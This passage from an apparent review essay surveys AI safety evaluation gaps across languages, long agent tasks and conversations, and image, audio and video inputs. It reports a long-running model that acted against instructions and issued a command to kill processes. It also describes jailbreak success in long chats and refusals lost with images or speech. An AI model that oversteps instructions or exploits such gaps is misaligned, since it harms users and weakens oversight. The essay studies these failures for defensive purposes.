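Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, infer from this history that companies patched the weakness that was easy to benchmark and left open the one that can be tested only with long conversations written and checked by native speakers. If they are right, the difficulty of measurement affected which users got protection as well as what got researched. But they call the pattern "a structural correspondence, not a demonstrated causal chain".

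The timing of the fix for single-message requests fits their account. An easy-to-run public test appeared in 2023, and the gap on that test closed within about three years. But companies may never have worked on that gap specifically. Models learned from more multilingual text over the same period, and better comprehension could have extended their English refusals to other languages.

Testing outside the benchmark can help separate the two. A model trained against translated English prompts might still fail on prompts written by native speakers. *AfriGuard* finds gaps on such prompts in 2026 models. Onuoha and colleagues cite another test in which refusals fell from about 90% in English to 40% in Hausa, though it had only 14 prompts per language. These results are only weak evidence of a targeted fix, because the tests also differ from MultiJail in their subjects and grading.

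The inference about long conversations is weaker. Models did worse in English than in African languages, even though researchers already had a public collection of 537 successful attacks in English. If a shortage of African-language data had left the models vulnerable, they should have done much better in English. Long attacks may be hard to stop even for a company that can measure them, since each message can look harmless by itself.

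Onuoha and colleagues describe the models in Marx and Dunaiski's study as "2026-era", but the models came out in 2024 and early 2025. The English collection of long attacks appeared only in August 2024, so developers had little time to respond to it. The study therefore can't show which weaknesses companies had left unfixed by 2026.

The data that Onuoha and colleagues compare are also mismatched, because most of the native single-message material they found in Hausa and Swahili consists of social media posts labelled for hate speech. These posts can help train a content filter, but they don't directly train a chatbot to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. Onuoha and colleagues also acknowledge that causation could be reversed, with companies neglecting long conversations in these languages because nobody had yet shown publicly that the attacks worked.

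The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a gap between languages closed after researchers had created an easy-to-run, public test for it, and that the test may have helped. In the models that Marx and Dunaiski tested, the larger remaining difference was between short and long exchanges, in English as much as in Swahili. Finding out whether language adds to the danger would require native speakers to run the same live attacks on current models in English and in Hausa.

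### What "covers 14 languages" can amount to

Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets, examining their Hausa, Swahili and French portions separately, 25 in all. They warn that a dataset advertised as "14 languages, 20,000 examples" may cover one of those languages with only a few hundred machine-translated prompts that one person checked.

Several Hausa slices come close to that description:

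- TukaBench, a jailbreak benchmark, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its public release contains 300. Its developers wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers corrected the machine translations.
- UbuntuGuard covers ten African languages. One native speaker checked 20 samples in each. Its Hausa policy documents scored 66.4 for translation quality, below the developers' own threshold of 70, but the developers released them anyway. The Swahili documents from the same process scored 93.3.
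- NaijaOffens advertises 17,150 labelled posts, but the folder that should hold them doesn't exist.

A count of languages shows none of these problems, which tend to occur together. Only 6 of the 25 slices included a measure of agreement between human labellers. For one Swahili slice, the kappa was 0.13, barely better than chance. Its creators had recruited local fact-checkers and documented their work unusually well, so Onuoha and colleagues suspect that agreement was low because the harm categories made little sense in Kenya.

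Counting examples can also mislead. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of posts, relabelled by different teams, so they aren't independent tests of a model. One of the four contains 101,014 items but adds almost no new text.

The audit also compared the kinds of harm that the datasets covered in each language. No dataset had self-harm material in Hausa. There was some in Swahili, but native speakers had written none of it from scratch. This omission is serious because people often speak about suicide indirectly, in idioms that a translator of English prompts would have no reason to include.

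But the shortage doesn't depend only on how much of a language is online. Swahili had native data on misinformation, which researchers had collected around an election, while French had none. Local priorities can evidently produce data that a language with more resources lacks. This fits an explanation based on ideas of harm better than one based on cost.

Onuoha and colleagues' audit has some of the weaknesses they criticise. Only one person rated each slice, and the team didn't measure how closely a second rater would have agreed. They found datasets by following citations, so they probably missed some, and they couldn't inspect companies' private data. Mustafa and Wu's review reaches similar conclusions, but the two aren't independent, because Mustafa mentored Onuoha and colleagues.

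### Flattery and lost helpfulness in other languages

Refusing harmful requests is only one part of safe behaviour. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested whether six small open models agreed with users' opinions in 38 languages. The models didn't write replies. For each prompt, Shah and colleagues supplied one sycophantic reply and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which the model considered more likely. A reply of N tokens, to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, got the score:

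score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Dividing by N stops the shorter reply from scoring higher just because it is short. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts on which the sycophantic reply scored higher.

The rate was 11 to 36 percentage points higher in the five least-covered languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones. Mistral 7B's rate, for example, was 28.0% in high-resource languages and 57.2% in those five. A model can avoid this gap in some languages with little data. Sarvam-M, which was built for Indian languages, had a rate of 20.5% in high-resource languages and 19.5% in the low-resource group, which included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, but its rate was 56.8% in the five least-covered languages.

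Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training collapses outside the languages it covers, but the models may have understood less in those languages rather than become more sycophantic. A model that understood nothing would choose the sycophantic reply about half the time, and most of the rates in the least-covered languages lie between 35% and 57%. Poor comprehension explains less well why several models chose the sycophantic reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, unless something in the wording of the replies favoured it.

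Safety training can also make a model less useful to people who ask harmless questions. Yoon and colleagues measured this by comparing four open models with versions whose refusals had been disabled. They used prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, in English and five other languages, and asked a judge model which answer was more helpful. The cost of safety training in language L is the share of comparisons that the version without refusals wins:

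cost(L) = P(unaligned answer preferred, given language L)

The extra burden on speakers of L, cost(L) − cost(English), was positive in most cases. Speakers of many of the languages gave up more helpfulness than English speakers did and got less protection from safety training. Outright refusals explained only part of the lost helpfulness. Even when both versions answered, the safety-trained one often gave less practical detail.

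Qwen3 was the exception, because its safety training reduced helpfulness less in other languages than in English, apparently because its safeguards engaged less often in them. Yoon and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training two small Qwen models on data that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one model and ordinary instructions for the other. The loss of helpfulness was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. This controlled experiment supports their method but reproduces the exception, not their main finding. It also fits the view that English safety training has its strongest effects, both good and bad, in English.

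## Whether short tests predict long tasks and long conversations

The models that Marx and Dunaiski tested mostly refused single harmful messages but often complied during longer attacks, even in English. A short test can therefore mislead even when the language stays the same, and how badly depends partly on what gets longer.

### Steps, turns and months

An agent's task grows by steps, such as running a command or opening a file, while a conversation grows by turns. One person's use of a chatbot can also build up over months, even if each chat lasts five minutes or less. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that researchers often confuse the length of a task with properties of the system that does it. For example, a model that can read a whole book at once may still start each session with no record of the last one.

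Besides computing time, testing agents on long tasks requires data on how long the tasks take people, which METR often lacks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. A commenter under *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimated that the incomplete human timings for two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years of work.

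Long conversations take a lot of work to grade. The grader has to read every message, because the fortieth reply may be harmful only in light of the user's third message.

Studies of prolonged use need participants who keep coming back. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT that paid each participant $100. At that rate, a thousand people would cost $100,000. A company can run a thousand agent tasks at the same time, but no amount of money lets it observe a month of use in less than a month.

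### How small risks add up

Let q be the chance that an agent commits a serious fault at any one step, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, and let n be the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one serious fault is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

When the chance of a fault at each step (q) is 0.1%, the chance of at least one fault in a task (P) is about 1% for ten steps and about 63% for a thousand. A developer who ran 50 ten-step tests would have a 61% chance of seeing no fault, and might then release an agent that goes wrong on most thousand-step jobs.

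Catching rare faults requires more testing, but not necessarily longer tests. If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at each step, independently of the other steps, a tester needs about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These can come from three 1,000-step tasks or from 300 ten-step tasks, which are much easier to write and grade. Short tests are inadequate only if the risk differs between early and late steps, or if some tasks are much riskier than others.

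In this invented example, four agents look the same over ten steps:

| Chance of a serious fault at each step | Over 10 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% at first, 0.3% after step 100 | 1% | 94% |
| 0.1% at first, 0.01% after step 100 | 1% | 17% |
| 1% on one task in ten, zero on the others | 1% | 10% |

Real agents' steps aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, an effect it calls self-conditioning. A manual review of failed runs on three agent benchmarks found a similar pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one case, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of succeeding. These shares are rough because people can disagree about which steps were mistakes.

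Self-conditioning makes long runs more dangerous than we would expect from short ones, because small mistakes have more time to lead to a serious one. It also concentrates serious faults in fewer runs. If an agent averages one serious fault per thousand-step run, independent faults would spoil 63% of runs, while faults that always came in clusters of ten would spoil about 10%, but much more severely.

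Chen and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went off course and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was, so a larger window may not prevent them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a breakdown.

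Some faults can't occur in a short run. When an agent's record grows too long, its software often replaces the older part with a summary. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that this can erase safety instructions from the start of the task, because a summary written to help finish the job can leave out a rule that hasn't come up since. A test that ends before the first summary can't reveal this fault, however often the test is run.

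Researchers have few tests for such problems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses two ideas for keeping agents aligned over long tasks: splitting the goal into parts that developers can align separately, and training agents to check periodically whether they are still on course. It found no benchmark in the literature it cites that measures whether either idea works over hours or days. Chen and colleagues' first search found only 10 papers that dealt mainly with the theory, limits or safety of long runs. That search probably understated the amount of safety work, because its terms mostly concerned building and testing agents. A further search aimed mostly at these subjects raised the number to 103, about 7% of the final collection.

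Chen and colleagues offer two rival explanations, both as hypotheses. The first is that methods for breaking a task into parts are fairly easy to demonstrate and publish, while finding out why an agent fails after many hours takes experience with large deployments, which few researchers had until recently. This fits the view that effort goes to problems that are easier to measure. The second is that researchers turn to a problem once its failures become visible.

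### The model that OpenAI paused

The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 shows how a failure can go unnoticed until a model works for long enough. The same model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and published its speedrun results against instructions.

The company's pre-deployment tests missed such behaviour partly because they suited models that gave up sooner. When earlier models met an obstacle, they stopped and went back to the user, so nobody saw what they might have done in the next hour. The new model often kept trying. A test that was long enough for one model may therefore be too short for its successor, even on the same task.

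Another reason was that many of the controls judged one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something no one would have approved. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the new model to remember them better and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer.

Besides writing tests based on the incidents, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it until the user has checked what happened. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of those, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed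 out, so the outcome was partly luck.

OpenAI then restored limited access and, by 20 July, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging but hard to weigh, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of runs or the share of bad actions that the monitor caught. The replay also couldn't reproduce the original incidents exactly, because the model can act differently each time.

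Longer runs also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it judged each step separately and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would interrupt 63% of harmless thousand-step runs. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

The incident is only weak evidence that OpenAI had avoided long tests because of their cost, since earlier models rarely persisted long enough for such tests to be informative. The new tests may also become too short if the next model persists even longer.

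### How far METR's time horizons reach

METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can handle. It is the length of task that a model is expected to complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The agent itself usually takes less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

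Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. If people give agents the longest jobs they can manage, and the number of steps grows in proportion, the chance of a serious fault at each step has to fall tenfold every year to keep the risk per job the same.

A 50% success rate is also far below what most people would accept for work that could do harm. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher rates. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, its success rate falls by half over each further stretch of the same length, as with radioactive decay. The horizon for a success rate of p is then:

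horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, Ord's formula gives a horizon of about 9 hours at 80% and only 23 minutes at 99%. The real figures may be lower, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with about three times under the formula. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

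Later analyses found that success rates fall quickly with length among fairly short tasks and more slowly among long ones. In 2026 Ord concluded from this that an agent's risk of failing declines as a task goes on. If he were right, short tests would lead us to overestimate the risk of failure on long tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the evidence can't support this conclusion. Suppose every task has a constant risk of failure, high for some tasks and low for others. Agents will fail most of the high-risk tasks, even short ones. The long tasks they complete will mostly be low-risk, so the average risk will seem to fall with length even though it is constant within each task. METR's results show how much tasks differ. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third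 and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao proposes running the same task more than once. If the risk per minute is a constant r, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−rt), and the chance of succeeding in two separate runs is:

e^(−rt) × e^(−rt) = e^(−r × 2t)

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. If the risk rises during the task, the two-hour task is harder than two one-hour runs, and if the risk falls, it is easier.

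When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's older data, the results for all five frontier models pointed to a rising risk. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and the same result could arise if human time is just a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI system. Zhao concludes that researchers need experiments that test the same task at several lengths. Even those experiments might not settle the safety question, because METR records whether an agent finished the job, and an agent can do harm while finishing it.

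The time a task takes a human seems to be an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who judged the second step by the first would have underestimated its difficulty.

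Long horizons are also uncertain because METR has had too few tasks that the newest models fail. Its January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The estimates of how long the tasks take people can also be wrong. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's evidence on the speed of progress is stronger than its evidence on how long a task a model can do today.

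METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and most have answers that a program can check. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) estimates that at an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated his benchmark figures from a separate capability score, so part of the difference may come from his method. METR has begun to add more open-ended tasks, including one in which models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on that task.

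### Safeguards that weaken as a chat goes on

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules after many messages over a long period. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened.

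Such a conversation would pass a test of the first reply. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain two ways single-turn tests miss harm. A harmful behaviour may appear only after several turns, as in OpenAI's example. Or replies that are harmless individually may do harm through repetition, as when a companion chatbot tells a lonely user every day that it understands them better than their friends do.

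Existing multi-turn tests mostly don't fill this gap. Ibrahim and colleagues cite reviews that found these tests were scarce and usually assumed a malicious user. A person in distress isn't trying to defeat the safeguards, and may cause a model to fail in ways an attacker wouldn't think of. A skilled attacker's success rate is also a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Attacks do have the practical advantage of producing failures quickly. If one in 10,000 long everyday conversations goes badly wrong, a tester needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Companies have that many conversations in their logs, but outside researchers rarely do.

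OpenAI's later tests imitate high-risk conversations, a compromise between attacks and typical chats. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* announced new methods for simulating extended conversations about mental health. It also reported that a court had grouped several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. The timing suggests that OpenAI developed these methods more because of public harm and legal pressure than because testing had become easier, although better simulations may have helped.

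The results so far are favourable but hard to compare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that an updated model broke the company's rules 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI considered the model more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that, after further training, safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

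A model that already gave safe responses 95% of the time couldn't give 50% more of them on the same kind of test, since the rate would exceed 100%. The 2026 scenarios were presumably much harder, or OpenAI calculated the improvement in another way. Without the starting rates, a reader can't tell whether safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The same update also addressed risks that build up across separate chats. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time. With the notes, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations, so some contained errors about people in serious difficulty.

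Adding turns to a test conversation doesn't always make the test more informative. When OpenAI used the openings of real conversations to forecast how often a model would misbehave, simulating more turns didn't improve the forecasts. Long simulated chats may be most useful for checking for failures that testers already have reason to expect late in a conversation.

### Following people for weeks

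Even a perfect record of a conversation doesn't show how it affected the person. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a grader can label a reply as warm or manipulative, but can't tell from the text whether it made someone dependent or changed a decision. Researchers have to measure these effects in the person, preferably more than once.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, compared text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice across personal, impersonal and open-ended conversations. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely (an estimated change of −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4) and spent slightly less time with other people (also −0.02). The study also found greater emotional dependence on the chatbot (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04), each on a five-point scale.

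Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots or something else, such as the holidays or the time of year, caused the overall changes in loneliness and socialising. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided this problem by assigning some people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, and others to play word games. The researchers sent reminders every day for the first week and every three or four days after that, repeated their surveys during the study, and followed up four weeks after the final interview. They waited until the end to ask for the chat records, because people who expect someone to read their chats may talk differently. Waiting meant that any participant could refuse to hand the records over.

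*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closest to testing whether a short encounter predicts the effects of a long one. The researchers found a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that made the model seek a closer relationship with the user, and they added or subtracted it to control the strength of this behaviour. A check with 297 people confirmed that this worked as intended without making the model less coherent. In one randomised trial, people talked to the AI repeatedly over a month. In another, 1,506 people talked to it once and returned a month later for a final survey. The effects depended on how strongly the model sought a relationship and on repeated exposure, so a single session was not enough to predict the effects of a month of use.

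About 87% of the single-session group completed the study, a high rate, but even a low dropout rate can hide harm. Suppose 5% of those who finish have become dependent on a chatbot, compared with 20% of those who drop out. With 13% dropping out, the true rate is about 7%, and researchers who counted only finishers would underestimate it by more than a quarter.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once trials with people have linked a model's behaviour to a particular harm, researchers can look for that behaviour with short automated tests. The steering study moved towards this by scoring 100 models on 100 prompts for how strongly they sought a relationship, and comparing them with the settings it had used on Llama. The link between these scores and effects on people comes from the month-long trial, which used one model, so someone would have to repeat at least part of the trial to find out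 whether a newer model with the same score affects people in the same way.

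## Whether red teaming in text covers images, sound and video

The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT included voice chats, which is unusual in safety research. Most testers type a prompt and read a reply, but people now also talk to models, show them photographs and ask them for pictures and video. Testers miss little by using only text if a model that refuses a written request also refuses it in a recording or a picture.

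### Counting tests by medium

The best-known count is in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, for which Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) gathered all the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and sorted them by type of output. Text accounted for 75% of the evaluations, only four covered audio, and none covered video. The researchers write that this distribution was not based on an assessment of where harm was likely, and suggest that it arose partly because text products spread first and research followed.

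They also describe how text tests shaped tests for other media. Researchers had measured bias in language models by checking which gender a model associated with each occupation. Prominent tests of image generators then used the same narrow measure, though pictures can stereotype people in many other ways.

Later reviews don't offer a comparable figure. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, says that the vast majority of more than 200 known evaluations focus on text, but takes this from an earlier source. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks but didn't sort them by medium. They found that 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and they describe current prompts as "optimized for ease of measurement". This is their interpretation of the designs,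 as they didn't study why developers chose them.

Narrower evidence suggests that the gap has shrunk since 2023 but not closed. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) lists 12 earlier safety datasets, of which six contain only text, three only images and three both. A year later, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its new speech benchmark with six earlier ones that covered audio, three of which also covered video. These benchmarks mostly test how models respond to sound or video, so they don't show how many tests now exist for models that produce it. In December 2025, *OmniGuard* still called programs that screen audio for harm "largely unexplored".

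The difficulty of grading is one reason for the slow progress. *AILuminate* (2025), an industry benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, covered only text. MLCommons had also built image tests, including 774 prompts for image generators, but kept them as internal pilots. It concluded that larger tests would need better automated graders for media other than text.

AI judges can disagree widely about which videos are harmful. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), three of them rated the same 32,592 generated clips with sound, and judged 58.5%, 49.0% and 38.5% of them harmful. A developer could therefore cut a model's apparent failure rate by about a third just by switching from the strictest judge to the most lenient.

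### How a refusal can get lost

A language model turns each word fragment into a list of numbers and does all its computation on those lists. To handle a picture, developers typically add an encoder, a network that cuts the image into small squares and produces a list of numbers for each one. A small network then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. Sound works in much the same way, with short slices of a recording in place of squares.

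The model can then answer questions about a picture even if nearly all its safety training was in text. But a picture of a dangerous request doesn't produce the same numbers as the typed request. The picture's numbers may be close enough to the text's for the model to understand what the user wants, but too different to trigger the refusal it learned from text.

*MMAligner* (2026) found this pattern in four open models. Their refusal rate for unsafe requests averaged about 58% in text and fell by about 32 percentage points when the requests included images. Two of the models refused less than 5% of the time. Further checks showed that the models usually still recognised the harmful intent when images were included, but answered anyway. Researchers have found that models also do this in low-resource languages.

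Some voice assistants avoid the problem by transcribing speech and giving the language model only the transcript. Refusals learned from text then work normally as long as the transcript is accurate, but the transcript doesn't record how the person sounded.

### The same request in several media

Newer models do better than those four when the other medium only carries words. For *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models fully complied with the plain-text requests 3.1% of the time on average. The researchers also compared long attacks run entirely in text with attacks that changed medium from one message to the next. In 24 comparisons, changing the medium never reliably helped the attacker, and in six of them it made success less likely. The choice of attack mattered far more, with full compliance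 ranging from 0% to 93% in text alone.

This is good news about one kind of transfer, in which the same words are put into another format. The software made each image by drawing the attacker's words on a blank canvas and each recording by reading them aloud, so the images and recordings added nothing to the text. Claude and GPT-4o received only text and images because they couldn't take audio or video.

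VoxSafeBench produced a similar result for ordinary harmful requests in speech. Most of the models refused more than 91% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in clear English speech (92.1%) than in English text (82.5%).

The results were different for secrets, such as account numbers and the keys that give software access to an online service. The benchmark includes requests to repeat, format or save these details, and a model fails if it restates them. Gemini 3 Pro failed 23.9% of the time in text, 77.7% in clear speech and 81.2% in speech with varied speakers and background noise. Several weaker models failed about 60% to 80% of the time in every medium, so they protected secrets poorly even in text. Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the English spoken items as sensitive when asked, yet leaked the secret in 88.8% of them. Whether this is harmful is debatable, since a person who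 asks an assistant to save an account number may want to hear it repeated. But a company that had tested Gemini 3 Pro only in text would have greatly overestimated how often it withheld such details in speech.

Privacy may be a more general weakness in speech. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that most models responded unsafely to spoken requests involving privacy and psychological harms more often than their own average, and to those involving physical and financial harms less often.

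The medium of the reply matters too. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, tested models that can produce both text and pictures:

| Model | Harmful output when replying in text | Harmful output when making or editing images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5–12.7% | 26.4–34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26.5–36.4% | 43.5–53.9% |

Each range covers several tasks, such as editing one image or combining two. Many of the image tasks paired a harmless picture with a harmless instruction that became harmful together, so a filter that checks each one alone will miss the harm. Lee and colleagues used the same set of harmful outcomes for all the image tasks but a different set for the text tasks, so the difference between the columns could come partly from harder image scenarios.

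### Turning text tests into speech

In 2024, when almost all safety tests were in text, OpenAI had to test GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak directly. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company used a speech generator to turn its existing text tests into recordings, played them to the model and graded a transcript of the reply. OpenAI writes that this let it reuse its datasets and tools, "greatly expanding our set of usable evaluations".

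When tested this way, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, and OpenAI concluded that refusals transferred well. That conclusion holds for clear speech that contains a dangerous request. But the recordings lacked most of what distinguishes spoken conversation from written conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that synthetic voices might not represent intonation, emotion, background noise or people talking over one another. A transcript of the reply also leaves out sound effects and sudden changes of voice. Weidinger and colleagues had warned about such gaps a year earlier, citing sarcasm and audio that imitates a real person.

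OpenAI also did some less convenient testing. It hired more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, and some used the model through the phone app as a customer would. It repeated some tests with the voices of 27 English speakers from many countries and found no difference in safety. It built a separate program to detect when the model spoke in an unapproved voice. To see whether the model's voice could change political opinions, it surveyed more than 3,800 people and contacted them again a week later.

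The expensive methods found problems that the converted tests could not. OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that poor audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards. It also noticed testers talking as if they had a bond with the model, including one who said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI did not report how often either problem occurred.

Researchers still convert text tests to other formats because it saves a lot of work. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, 2026) turned text tests of tool use into audio and reused the answer keys, but varied the speakers and added noise. On one of the tests, models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower in speech than in text.

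### Risks that only a listener would notice

VoxSafeBench also has tests that nobody could run in text. In one, an adult's voice asks how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall, and then a child's voice asks the same thing. In others, the speaker slurs their words while asking how to start a car, or a child is audible in the background of a request meant for adults. The table gives the share of requests that a model answered as if it had heard nothing unusual:

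| What the recording reveals | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Text models told in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 100% | 59.5% | 7.5% |
| The speaker is angry and asking about a dangerous tool | 91.3% | 60.0% | 11.2% |
| The speaker's words are slurred | 94.9% | 23.5% | 0% |
| A child is audible in the background | 97.5% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

The last column gives the safest result from three strong text models that read the same request with a note such as "The speaker is a child". The text models nearly always adapted their answers. The leading speech models could usually identify the child or the slurring when Wang and colleagues asked them directly, so they had mostly detected the cue but failed to act on it. The speech models performed this badly even when given a general reminder that the right answer might depend on the speaker or the surroundings.

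The comparison somewhat favours text, because a written note draws attention to the one fact that matters. The scoring is also strict, since a model gets credit only if it mentions the cue. A model that gave a child safer advice without mentioning the cue would get none.

Most of the recordings are synthetic, which was the only practical way to change a voice without changing anything else. When Wang and colleagues repeated four of the tests with human speakers, average scores changed by about three percentage points or less. They discarded any synthetic clip that a transcription program got more than 5% wrong, which removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the varieties of Chinese. An automatic quality check can therefore make a speech test less representative of speakers for whom the technology already works badly.

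Two months after VoxSafeBench appeared, *ParaBridge* (2026) used it to test a method for getting a model to act on such cues. In one example, the improved model noticed a child in the background and replaced adult content with something suitable for a family. As with translated jailbreaks, a public test gave researchers something to improve against, but the method is a research prototype and still far from being a fix in products.

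OpenAI has changed its methods since GPT-4o. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July, covers voice models that can listen while they speak and describes tests built from recordings that users had agreed to share. Red teamers also tried childlike voices, disturbed audio and conversations that might encourage emotional reliance. OpenAI says later rounds confirmed its fixes but gives no failure rates for this work.

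It does give scores for another set of tests, which used synthetic speech. OpenAI reports that the share of safe responses about self-harm rose from 72% with the old voice mode to 98% with GPT-Live-1, and the share about emotional reliance rose from 72% to 91%. On the recordings from real users, the emotional reliance score fell from 88% to 82%, a change too small to be statistically reliable. OpenAI notes that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that success with synthetic prompts may not carry over to them.

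Even the gains are hard to interpret. OpenAI chose real recordings that the old models had handled badly, and aimed the synthetic prompts at areas where it expected its existing models to struggle. Almost any new model would look better on a test made up of its predecessor's mistakes. OpenAI also says it transcribed the users' recordings before generating the new model's replies. If the model worked from those transcripts, it was tested on real users' words without the sound of their voices.

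### When the test itself is a crime

Child sexual abuse imagery is among the worst things an image generator can produce, and the main obstacle to testing for it has been legal. A tester who checks whether a model will produce it may end up making some, and making or possessing it is a serious offence. This obstacle remains even for a rich company that can pay for computing time and native speakers.

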